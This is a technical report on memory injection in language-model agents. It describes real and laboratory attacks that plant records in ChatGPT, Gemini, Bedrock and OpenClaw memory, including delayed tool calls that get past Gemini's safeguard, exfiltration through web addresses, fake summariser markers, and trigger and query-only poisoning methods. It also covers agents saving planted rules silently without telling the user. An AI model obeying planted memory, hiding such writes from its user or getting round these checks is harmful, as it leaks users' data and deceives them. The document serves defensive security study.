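# Persistent memory injection in language-model agents and what it shows about injection into weights

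## Agent memory, prompt injection and model weights

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model carry out tasks with tools. The model chooses each step, such as reading email, opening web pages, editing files or running code. Many agents also have long-term memory, which is text they save in one session and read in later ones. Memory injection, which many papers call memory poisoning, means planting an attacker's content in that memory. An attacker can do this by writing something the agent will read during ordinary work, such as an email, in a form that the agent will store. The attacker needs no access to the user's account or to the machine that holds the memory.

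A system can remember by saving text. It can also keep training while people use it, so that what it reads changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Findings about attacks on stored text may or may not hold for a system that keeps training in this way.

### Why a model forgets

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model's information about the current conversation must therefore come from the text it is given, which developers call the context. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of developer documentation, describes this text as a "working memory", distinct from the training data. For most of Anthropic's current models, the context can hold up to a million tokens.

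According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the interface developers use to reach Claude, Anthropic's model, is stateless, so the application sends the full conversation again with each new message. A chat feels continuous only because the model processes this whole history each time it replies. When the user opens a new session, the application sends nothing from the old one, so the model has no access to the earlier conversation.

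Longer contexts do not solve this. Accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up. More importantly, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger window helps a model within a session but carries nothing into the next. Something outside the model has to save text and put it back into the context later.

### What products store

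ChatGPT's memory began with saved facts about the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, says that the April 2024 version wrote memories only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and picks out useful context without being asked. The 2026 version builds on that process and also revises stored memories, changing "going to Singapore" to "went to Singapore" once July is over.

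This memory also draws on more sources than it used to. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Availability depends on plan and region. Gmail matters here because a stranger can put text into a user's inbox.

Agents that work for hours produce more text than a context can hold, so many of them condense the earlier part into a summary and continue from there, which developers call compaction. Some agents also save the summary to long-term memory when the context fills up or the session ends. Others keep a record of past tasks, including what they tried and how it turned out, and look up similar cases when a new request comes in. The search often uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar numbers for texts on similar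 subjects. The system compares the request's embedding with those of the stored records and returns the closest few.

Another kind of memory consists of files that the agent edits itself. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude can create, read, change and delete files that outlast the session. In the documentation's example, a user wants help with a customer service ticket. Claude lists the directory, finds a file of service guidelines, reads it and applies it to the reply. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also writes notes on the user's corrections and preferences and maintains an index of them. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, load at the start of every conversation. The notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them.

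Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort long-term memory by what it contains. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the environment, experience memory holds past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory holds reusable sets of steps that the agent loads and follows. They rate procedural memory as the higher-impact target because it directly governs what the agent does. The line between factual and procedural memory is not sharp, since an agent will treat a fact such as "The user prefers short replies" much like an order.

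### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system gives a model a set of CVs and instructs it to assess whether each one meets the requirements of a job. One applicant has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve them for interview.

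This injection is indirect because the text arrives in a file and the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. If the applicant had typed the same line into a chat box in that system, the injection would have been direct. Indirect injection is the greater worry for agents with memory, since their work is largely reading what other people wrote.

A similar problem arose in databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. For years attackers could type fragments of SQL into a web form and have the database execute them. The fix was to send the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no such fix and may never have one. A model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, and nothing in that operation marks one part of the sequence as an instruction and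 another as data.

Developers try to add the distinction by labeling text with its source (the developer, the user or a tool) and training models to use a tool's output without obeying it. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Filtering out suspicious phrases also has limits, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing what an attacker wants.

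Resistance to injection is nonetheless improving. Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection. But injection can still succeed against a more robust model, and if the system has memory, a single success can affect later sessions.

### How storage prolongs an injection

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with invoices. An agent reads an email containing an instruction, disguised as a user preference, to forward outgoing invoices to an attacker's address. An agent without long-term memory might follow the instruction and leak one invoice, but the damage stops when the session ends and the email is no longer in the context. An agent with memory might save the instruction as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

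The second case differs from the first in how long the injection lasts and how trustworthy it appears. An ordinary prompt injection has to be in the context each time it takes effect, whereas memory injection, as Dash and colleagues stress, needs only one successful write. A careful model might also have doubted the email because it came from a stranger, but the memory entry reads as something the user wants. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from (its provenance), so the agent that later reads the entry may have no way to tell that a stranger wrote it.

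Detection gets harder for a related reason. A filter that examines one exchange at a time checks the email before anything bad has happened and the invoice when the email is no longer present, so it never examines the two together. Lin and colleagues identify this difficulty in delayed attacks generally.

A stored instruction may still not affect what the agent does. The agent may save the email in a garbled form, fail to retrieve the record when an invoice arrives, or retrieve it and ignore it. Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Explaining these differences requires examining storage, retrieval and use separately.

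### The memory cycle

Yang and colleagues describe an agent's memory with two formulas. Number the sessions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let t stand for any one of them. After session t, the system updates its memory:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, τ_t)

Here M_t is the content of the memory store after session t, and M_{t-1} is its content after the previous session. The store starts empty, so M_0 is empty. The symbol τ_t (tau) is the full record of session t: the user's request, each action the agent took, the result of each action, and the final response. U is the update, which may add the record unchanged, extract a few facts, link new entries to old ones, or merge several entries into one. Yang and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the form of U.

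Before a session begins, the system reads from the store:

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, x_t)

The user's request is x_t, and ρ is the retrieval method, which could be a search for the stored records whose embeddings are closest to the request, or something more elaborate. Retrieval returns the text c_t. The system joins this text to the request and gives both to the model.

Suppose the agent reads the attacker's email in session 4. The email is then part of τ_4, because the action of opening the inbox returned it. After U processes τ_4, M_4 may contain an entry about forwarding invoices. In session 9, the user asks the agent to send a customer an invoice (x_9), and retrieval searches M_8. If the entry is still there and is similar enough to the request, it becomes part of c_9, even though the attacker has done nothing since session 4.

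The path from the email to the forwarded invoice has four stages. In the write stage, U puts some form of the attacker's content into the store, creating an entry called a planted record. Dash and colleagues distinguish four ways a write can happen: an instruction to store something, a standing policy in the developer's instructions to save whatever seems relevant, compaction, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the keep stage, the record has to survive every further application of U, any of which might rewrite it, merge it with others or drop it. Merging and rewriting stored experience into a more compact form is called consolidation. In the retrieve stage, ρ has to return the record for some later request. In the act stage, the model has to follow the record. An attack that fails at any stage has no effect in the later session, so a count of successful writes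 alone can exaggerate the danger. Lin and colleagues use a similar scheme that also covers how records spread between agents and how they are removed.

The formulas describe real products only roughly. Claude Code writes notes while a session is still running, and ChatGPT's background process draws on many conversations at once. In both products, though, text still enters memory, stays there for a time and then returns to the model's context.

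### Memory in the weights

So far, the store has been separate from the model, and the weights have stayed fixed. Training changes the weights through a long series of gradient steps. In each step, the training program gives the model some text and measures how badly the model predicted it. The program then calculates, for each weight, which direction of small change would improve the prediction, and moves the weight slightly that way. For example, if the text is a sentence about sending invoices to the accounts office and the model gave the word "accounts" a probability of 2%, the probability might be 3% after the step. The step makes the model slightly more likely to produce the sentence, and probably others like it, without saving a copy of the sentence anywhere.

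Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation, so developers often leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. An operator can store an adapter separately, load it for one user or one task, and discard it to get the unmodified model back.

Training normally finishes before a model goes into use. In test-time training, or test-time learning, the system takes gradient steps on the inputs it receives while in use. It could process a long document that way and answer questions about it after the document has left the context. This makes weight-level injection possible, which means changing a model's later behaviour by getting chosen content into the data that updates its weights.

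Some agents store memories as numbers without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues mention MemT-1.0, which writes each update into a matrix of numbers and leaves the learned weights unchanged. Correcting a fact in such a memory already requires evidence about which updates led to which later recall, because there is no sentence to find and edit. Text memories can also end up being used for training. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models if the user has the relevant setting switched on.

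For a system that remembers by training, M_t in the first formula would be the weights or an adapter, and U would be a run of gradient steps on the session. The second formula has no obvious counterpart, because the weights take part in everything the model computes and no separate search selects which memories to use. An investigator who suspects a planted rule about invoices therefore has no list of records to check. How do writing, keeping, retrieving and acting change when U changes weights instead of text?

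## How outside text gets written into a product's memory

Injection into text memory is easier to study than injection into weights, because researchers have already attacked text memory in products that people use. Since 2024 they have planted records in ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, an agent built on Amazon's cloud platform and several open-source agents. Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts or test systems, so they show that a write was possible at the time but not how often attackers try. The one survey of real attempts, by Microsoft, found ordinary companies promoting themselves.

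### Memory tools

In the first version of ChatGPT's memory, the model saved each note about the user by calling a tool. A user who asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies would see a small "Memory updated" notice and could click it to read the new note.

The model that called this tool also read other people's documents. *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports his tests of whether text in those documents could make the model call the tool. In the simplest attack, the user referred to a Google Doc in a chat, and ChatGPT read it and saved each bullet point as a memory, which a new chat then used. An uploaded image also worked. A single injection could create dozens of false memories or delete all the existing ones.

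Injecting a memory through browsing was harder. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's web page but did not call the memory tool. He first suspected that the application blocked tool calls once outside text had entered a chat, whatever the text said. He then found that ChatGPT sometimes produced both an image and a memory when a page asked for them together, which ruled out a strict block. The resistance probably came from a language model's judgment, which a different wording could sometimes get past.

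Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI closed the report as a "model safety issue" rather than a security vulnerability. He disagreed, because an outsider could change data in a user's profile and so affect every later conversation. The classification matters because companies usually correct unwanted model behaviour by training, which makes failures rarer without ruling them out. They would normally block unauthorised changes to account data in code.

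Rehberger continued to publish demonstrations. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, the planted record is worded like a user preference. It caused ChatGPT to answer every question in every new chat with a notice that the service was under maintenance, until the user found and deleted the record.

In June 2024 he sent OpenAI a more serious case, which he later published as Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. It combined memory injection with an older method of exfiltration. When a reply from ChatGPT includes an image, the app requests the image from a web address in the reply. If an injection gets ChatGPT to put the user's data into that address, the request sends the data to the attacker's server. OpenAI had received a report of this method in April 2023 and added a safety check on addresses that December, but only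 in the web version of the app. The macOS app, released in 2024, was still vulnerable.

The user had to ask the macOS app to read an untrusted website or document only once for text in it to make ChatGPT save exfiltration instructions to its memory. From then on, ChatGPT sent the attacker every message the user typed and every reply, in both the current chat and new ones. The image that carried the data could be invisible. The attacker's original text stopped working in July, but Rehberger found a replacement that worked.

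OpenAI released a fix in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. It closed the image channel, but Rehberger states that text from a website or document could still trigger the memory tool and store arbitrary memories. OpenAI had blocked one harmful action at the act stage of the memory cycle, while writing, keeping and retrieving worked as before. An attacker could still plant false facts or a record like the maintenance notice. A record with exfiltration instructions could also stay in memory until someone found another way to get the data out.

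Google had a stricter safeguard on writing to memory. Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while processing outside text. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on Embrace The Red, explains how Rehberger got around this by delaying the write until the user's next message. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini end its summary with a question that invites a certain common reply, and include an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives that reply. The safeguard doesn't block this because Gemini hasn't yet tried to save anything. When the user answers, Gemini treats the answer as a request to save the facts and calls the memory tool. In the demonstration, it recorded that Rehberger was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

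Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. There are grounds for that view, since the user has to continue the conversation and Gemini displays a notice, with a link to the saved information, when it writes a memory. A careful reader might also spot the planted instruction in the summary. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual can still be significant. His post mentions the possibility of a fix but does not report one.

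Techzine, a technology news site, described an earlier attack on Gemini that used the same kind of delay to exfiltrate data. Google restricted the links that carried the data out but took no further steps against the delay itself, much as OpenAI had closed the image channel but left the memory write possible. Injected text could also arrive through channels other than uploaded documents. Nassi, Cohen and Yair launched five classes of attack on Gemini assistants, including permanent memory poisoning, through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents.

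By late 2025, ChatGPT could connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and OpenAI had some strict rules in place. According to *ZombieAgent*, a report by the security company Radware, a chat that had used one of these connections could not then use memory. ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. It also would not add anything to an address before opening it, which should have stopped attackers from getting it to append a user's data.

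Radware found a way past all three. Text in a file the user shared could still make ChatGPT write to memory. The rule about connections stopped ChatGPT from going from Gmail to memory, but not from memory to Gmail. Radware therefore planted a record that contained no web address. It instructed ChatGPT to open a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions inside. The email listed ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the user's data by opening the matching addresses in sequence. Radware also planted a record instructing ChatGPT to save any sensitive information the user mentioned, so that there would be more to steal.

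Because the instructions were in the email, the attacker could presumably change them by sending a new email, without writing to memory again. Radware also altered a stored medical history and got harmful medical advice as a result. It reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware does not explain whether the fix prevents a shared file from writing to memory or only stops data from being sent out.

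### Automatic session summaries

A product can also write to memory without any tool call during the conversation. Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, can use a model to summarise each session when it ends. The service adds the summary to the agent's instructions in later sessions, and developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a proof-of-concept attack on this process.

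The team built a travel chatbot that could book trips and read web pages. The attacker controlled a web page containing hidden text and persuaded the user to give the chatbot the link. The chatbot read the page and replied normally, because the attacker had written the hidden text for the summariser, not the chatbot.

When the session ended, Bedrock placed the conversation, including the content of the page, in a prompt for the summarising model. Markers in that prompt show where the conversation starts and ends. The page contained fake markers, which made the attacker's text appear to be outside the conversation, among the summariser's own instructions. Amazon's default prompt requires each summary to cover the user's goals and the assistant's actions, and allows other topics. The model added a topic containing the attacker's instructions, and Bedrock stored it with the rest of the summary.

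Several days later the user returned and booked a trip, and the booking went through as usual. In the background, the chatbot put the booking details into a web address on the attacker's server and opened it with its page-reading tool. The user saw no sign that anything had been written to the chatbot's memory or that the booking details had been stolen.

Unit 42 used Amazon's default prompts but did not turn on Guardrails, an optional filter that can screen for prompt attacks. It attributes the result to language models' general weakness to prompt injection and does not call it a vulnerability in Bedrock. Amazon says developers can easily prevent the attack with features the platform already offers, mainly that filter. Unit 42 gives no success rate with or without the filter, so the demonstration shows that an automatic summary can carry an injection into memory but not how reliably it would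 do so on a protected system.

### Prefilled links

Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a prompt already filled in. Some websites use such links for buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were also including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future conversations. In the most aggressive cases, companies tried to put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

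Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. Microsoft found that all the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. It traced the trend to freely available software marketed as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". A company can add such a button just by installing a plugin.

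These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the records, and it says success varied by assistant and over time. In multiple cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The article's examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a vendor because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

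Even so, the method gets around the labels that developers use to separate the user's words from those of a web page. A prefilled link puts the company's words into the user's own message. The label is then correct, since the user did open the link, but it gives the model no reason for suspicion. The request itself also looks ordinary, because someone might sincerely ask an assistant to remember a favourite news site in much the same words.

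### Files the agent edits

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its memory in text files that it edits itself. Some contain the user's profile, long-term notes and the agent's standing instructions, and the agent loads these for every task. Others contain daily notes, which it looks up when needed. It can also work on a schedule, checking an inbox for urgent messages while the user is away.

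In one test in *ZoneClaw* (2026), the user asks the agent to read all unread email, update its memory file and report anything new. One email contains a false rule about who should receive certain messages, along with a plausible compliance reason. The agent saves the rule next to three genuine facts. In a later session, the user asks it to email Sarah without saying who else could receive the message, so the agent follows the planted rule and blind-copies a recipient chosen by the attacker. In a second run, a monitor inspects the memory update and allows it because the compliance reason seems good enough.

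Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, study a harder task for the attacker, who can send only one email, never sees how the agent responds and does not know which model the agent uses. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the false record, says nothing that would reveal this to the user, and acts on the record in a later session.

Their attack, MemGhost, relies on a small language model that they trained to write such emails. During training, they tested each draft on an imitation agent and had another model score the outcome. A draft scored well if it got the record into memory and the agent's reply did not reveal this. Records in files that load every time received full credit, while records in notes that the agent would have to look up received a fifth as much. The trained model could write an email for a new target record in a single pass.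 Zhang and colleagues think it learned to present the false record as established knowledge, which the agent then routinely saves.

They tested the emails on 56 cases kept out of training. The table shows the share of these cases in which all three conditions were met, first when the agent checked email on a schedule and then when a user asked it to.

| Model running the agent | Scheduled check | User's request |
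|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

By comparison, simple handwritten emails that ordered the agent to silently save the record never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. Testing with only these emails would have made both models look safe.

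The lower rates in the right-hand column have more than one cause. With MiniMax-M2.5, the agent saved the record in 98.2% of cases when a user was present, but the model tends to print its reasoning, which usually exposed the attack. Sonnet 4.6 saved the record less often. When the user also asked the agent to list what it had checked and done, the rate for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%, although the agent still saved the record in 67.9% of cases. Much of the danger therefore depends on how little the agent tells its user. Zhang and colleagues expect the danger to grow as developers train agents to work without commentary.

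The rates probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Every test began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter. Zhang and colleagues had also started with 200 candidate cases and kept only the 108 in which a record they inserted by hand changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This selected for false records that the agent tended to act on. Newer models may also resist better than the ones they tested.

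The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw and beyond text files. With GPT-5.4 and a scheduled check, the emails succeeded in about 80% of cases on two other agents, NanoClaw and Hermes. They succeeded in 85.7% of cases on OpenClaw when a searchable database called Mem0 replaced the text files. Zhang and colleagues planned to notify the agents' developers and the model companies before publication, and their paper reports no fix.

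### Four write channels

These cases are easier to compare using the four write channels distinguished by Dash and colleagues, who define each channel by what starts the write and what decides its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something | The request itself | ChatGPT's memory tool, Gemini, the shared file, prefilled links |
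| Standing policy | Any text the agent reads | The model's view of what is worth keeping | MemGhost, in part |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The summarising model and its prompt | Bedrock |
| Task turned into procedure | A sign that the work is reusable, such as recovery from an error | The model's view of what the procedure includes | None of the product cases |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. In the test with the false routing rule, the user requested the update but the agent chose what to save, so the write falls between an explicit instruction and a standing policy. The Bedrock attack exploited the summary written at the end of a session, but the page also gave the summariser direct instructions. Dash and colleagues' own, subtler attack on compaction repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, across the texts an agent reads, and the summariser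 treats the repetition as a sign of importance.

Dash and colleagues exploited the procedure channel in laboratory tests on Hermes, an agent that turns completed tasks into saved skills. If an attacker's text gets the agent to take an extra step during a task, that step can become part of the skill. Hermes does not inspect the content of a new skill before storing it. None of the product cases here uses this channel.

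The channels also differ in whether and when a user could notice the injected memory. A call to a memory tool happens during the conversation, so the product can display a notification, as ChatGPT and Gemini did. A session summary is written after the user has stopped reading. With a standing policy, the user may see a notification and find nothing wrong, because the record looks like an ordinary fact.

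### Memory controls in late 2026

Vendors sometimes move from one channel to another. ChatGPT moved to background processing, while Claude moved away from it. Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, says that Claude now adds topics to memory during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so a record that enters through a Cowork task can affect an ordinary chat.

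Claude saves ordinary topics to memory without being asked and without notifying the user, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It saves sensitive topics, such as health, only if the user has opted in, and it shows a notice each time. Users can read, edit and delete each topic, or turn memory off for a single chat before it starts. The page describes one exclusion based on where information came from: Claude is designed to save nothing from a chat once it has used the person's linked financial accounts there. The page lists no similar exclusion for chats in which Claude has read a stranger's email or web page.

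ChatGPT makes tracing easier with a Sources view, which can list the past chat, file or connected email that contributed to a personalised answer and lets the user open it. OpenAI warns that this view may not show every factor, and that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may leave things out, so a user who finds nothing suspicious in either place cannot rule out an injected memory. Temporary chats do not create memories unless the user saves them as regular chats.

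Gemini usually labels answers that saved information has influenced, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake. For subscribers in the United States, a feature called Personal Intelligence also draws on past chats and connected services such as Gmail. The user can switch it off for one chat, but Google notes that Gemini may still save that chat and use it to personalise another, so the switch limits what Gemini draws on more than what it saves.

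According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, administrators have limited control over Copilot's memory. Microsoft's security researchers advise companies to search their email and click records for links that contain memory instructions. This search can show who clicked a link, but not whether Copilot saved anything. Microsoft says that memory actions leave no entries in the audit log, so administrators would have to search the stored memories to find out. They can turn the feature off, but they cannot restrict what kinds of information it saves or set an expiry date. A saved memory stays until someone deletes it, even if the user has deleted the chat that produced it.

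## How a planted record survives and is retrieved

To reach the model in a later session, a planted record must survive any rewriting by the memory system and then rank above most of the agent's other records at retrieval. The first two studies of these attacks, from 2024 and 2025, used agents that stored records unchanged. Later researchers tried the same attacks on memories that held more records and on systems that rewrite what they save, and the attacks often did much worse.

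### Similarity search

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text and defines a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Agents usually find the stored records closest to a request using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In many agents, each record contains a past request and the agent's solution, and the search compares the new request only with the past requests.

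Suppose a user asks an agent to send a customer an invoice, and the agent's memory holds five records. The scores are invented for illustration.

| Record | Similarity to the request |
|---|---:|
| The user sends invoices as PDF attachments | 0.81 |
| Planted: copy every invoice to an outside address | 0.78 |
| This customer pays within 30 days | 0.66 |
| Tax forms are in the accounts folder | 0.52 |
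| The user prefers morning meetings | 0.17 |

If the search returns the top three, the model receives the planted record together with two legitimate ones.

Now suppose the agent saves forty more records about invoices. Twelve of them score between 0.82 and 0.90, and the rest score below 0.78. The search still returns three records, and all three now come from those twelve. The planted record is intact and still scores 0.78, but it ranks fourteenth. Forty records about the user's holidays would not have displaced it, because they would all have scored far below it.

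### AgentPoison

An attacker can get around this crowding by making certain requests produce unusual embeddings. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a trigger, a short phrase that the attacker chooses. The planted records take effect only when a request contains the trigger, and the agent otherwise behaves almost normally.

The attack assumes that the attacker can add a few records directly to the agent's memory and inspect the embedding model while designing the trigger, and that the trigger somehow gets into a user's request. Chen and colleagues argue that direct access to memory is realistic when an agent relies on an outside retrieval service or on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They also found that triggers designed for one embedding model often worked with others, so an attacker may not need to know which one the agent uses.

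To find a trigger x, a program repeatedly replaces single tokens in a candidate phrase and keeps the changes that best solve this problem:

minimise L_uni(x) + λ·L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

Each L is a penalty. L_uni falls as requests containing the trigger move away from ordinary records in the embedding space, and L_cpt falls as those requests move closer to one another. The number λ sets the balance between the two. L_tar falls as the model becomes more likely to take the attacker's chosen action, and L_coh falls as the request reads more naturally. The two η values are the highest L_tar and L_coh the attacker will accept.

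In the invoice example, a trigger would move the request into an almost empty region of the space, where its only near neighbours are the planted records, which contain the same trigger. Having forty thousand ordinary invoice records instead of forty would then make little difference, because they would all be far away.

Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent, an agent that answers general-knowledge questions and one that queries health records. They counted a retrieval as successful only if every record it returned was planted. The ranges below cover two language models and two types of embedding model for each agent.

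| Agent | Records in memory | Planted records | Successful retrieval | Harmful outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 78–84% | 55–60% |
| General knowledge | 10,000 | 4 | 58–67% | 59–73% |
| Health records | about 700 | 2 | 97–100% | 54–69% |

On average, retrieval succeeded for 81.2% of requests with the trigger, and 62.6% ended in the harmful outcome. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, not the rate of harmful outcomes. The abstract also says that less than 0.1% of the memory was planted, but for the health records agent the share was nearly 0.3%.

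Even the final column may not measure only the planted records' effect. In one test of the health records agent, retrieval succeeded 96.7% of the time, and the model then took the attacker's chosen action in only 7.7% of cases. But Chen and colleagues counted a harmful outcome for 68.9% of requests, so most of those outcomes came about in some other way.

The health records agent started with four records. Chen and colleagues added about 700 because nearly every attack they tried, including older and cruder ones, worked against such a small memory.

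### MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs neither a trigger nor direct access to memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask the agent questions and read its answers. MINJA relies on the agent storing each question with the reasoning it used to answer it, and later using records of similar questions as worked examples.

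Suppose an attacker wants the agent to use patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. The attacker needs a record that pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that leads to B. The agent writes the reasoning, so the attacker prompts it by asking a question about A and adding a false reason for looking under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, answers from B's data and stores the exchange.

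The attacker then asks again with part of the false reason removed. The search returns the earlier exchange as an example, and the agent copies the reasoning in that example despite the weaker prompt. After a few rounds, the attacker can ask an ordinary question and still get the misleading reasoning. The resulting record contains an ordinary question, so it closely matches what a real user would ask about patient A.

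MINJA harms other people only if the agent keeps one memory for all its users. With separate memories, the attacker would have to take over the victim's account. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for the workplace chat service Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up shared context. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting concerns training and does not let one user's chat retrieve another user's records.

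Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o: a shopping agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent, which they tested on two hospital databases. For each test they chose a victim term, such as a patient number or a product, and a target term to replace it. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 questions from ordinary users. The agents produced the misleading reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, a measure close to a write rate, and followed it in 76.8% of later questions about the victim term. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Answers to other questions hardly changed, except that the question-answering agent's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points.

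These conditions favoured the attacker. Each memory started empty or with four records, and none of the ordinary users' questions mentioned the victim term. When a user later asked about patient A, the agent would therefore retrieve many planted records about A and almost no legitimate ones.

### Competition from legitimate records

Dong and colleagues tested the attack with more ordinary questions in memory. Increasing the number from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MIMIC-III from 68.9% to 31.1%. With 100, the rate was still 88.9% on the other hospital database and 97.8% for the shopping agent. They suspect MIMIC-III differed because its questions are short and take the same form for every patient, so a legitimate question about one patient can outrank a planted question about another.

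Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, also gave the agent legitimate records about the victim. With an initially empty memory, two attack questions and a search that returned up to three records, the attack changed the answer in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, success fell to about 6% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama.

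With Llama, the agent still stored the attacker's content about 99% of the time, so an investigator who looked only at writes would have seen an almost perfect attack. Sunil and colleagues think the model followed the correct examples that came up alongside or instead of the planted ones. When the search returned more records, the planted ones had more influence:

| Maximum records returned | Success with GPT-4o-mini | Success with Llama 3.1 8B |
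|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 27% |

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very hard to carry out on a real hospital system with millions of records, but their evidence is thin. They tested one pair of patients, and their agent compared texts by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) instead of by embeddings. They used two or four attack questions, all of which still contained part of the false reason. That extra text made the planted questions longer and so less similar to a real user's question, a problem that MINJA's gradual shortening solves. Most of the hospital's records would also concern other patients and might never compete with the planted ones for retrieval.

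Still, other researchers have also found that full memories make attacks less effective, though by very different amounts. In tests reported in *MEMSAD* (2026), a memory of 1,000 records diluted MINJA's planted content by a factor of 4.6, while a request with AgentPoison's trigger retrieved planted records every time. The second result is expected from the geometry, since the trigger moves the request away from the legitimate records. In another 2026 paper titled *MemPoison*, unrelated to the one by Wang and colleagues, corruption fell by 11 to 25 percentage points as memories grew from 50 to 500 records, but 39% to 44% remained. Only about a tenth of the background records concerned the same subject as the attack, so most of the added records competed little with the planted ones.

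Returning more records can weaken an attack. Wang and colleagues planted five records and varied how many the search returned. Cruder attacks did best when the search returned about five. Beyond that, every additional record was legitimate, and the model began to rely on those instead.

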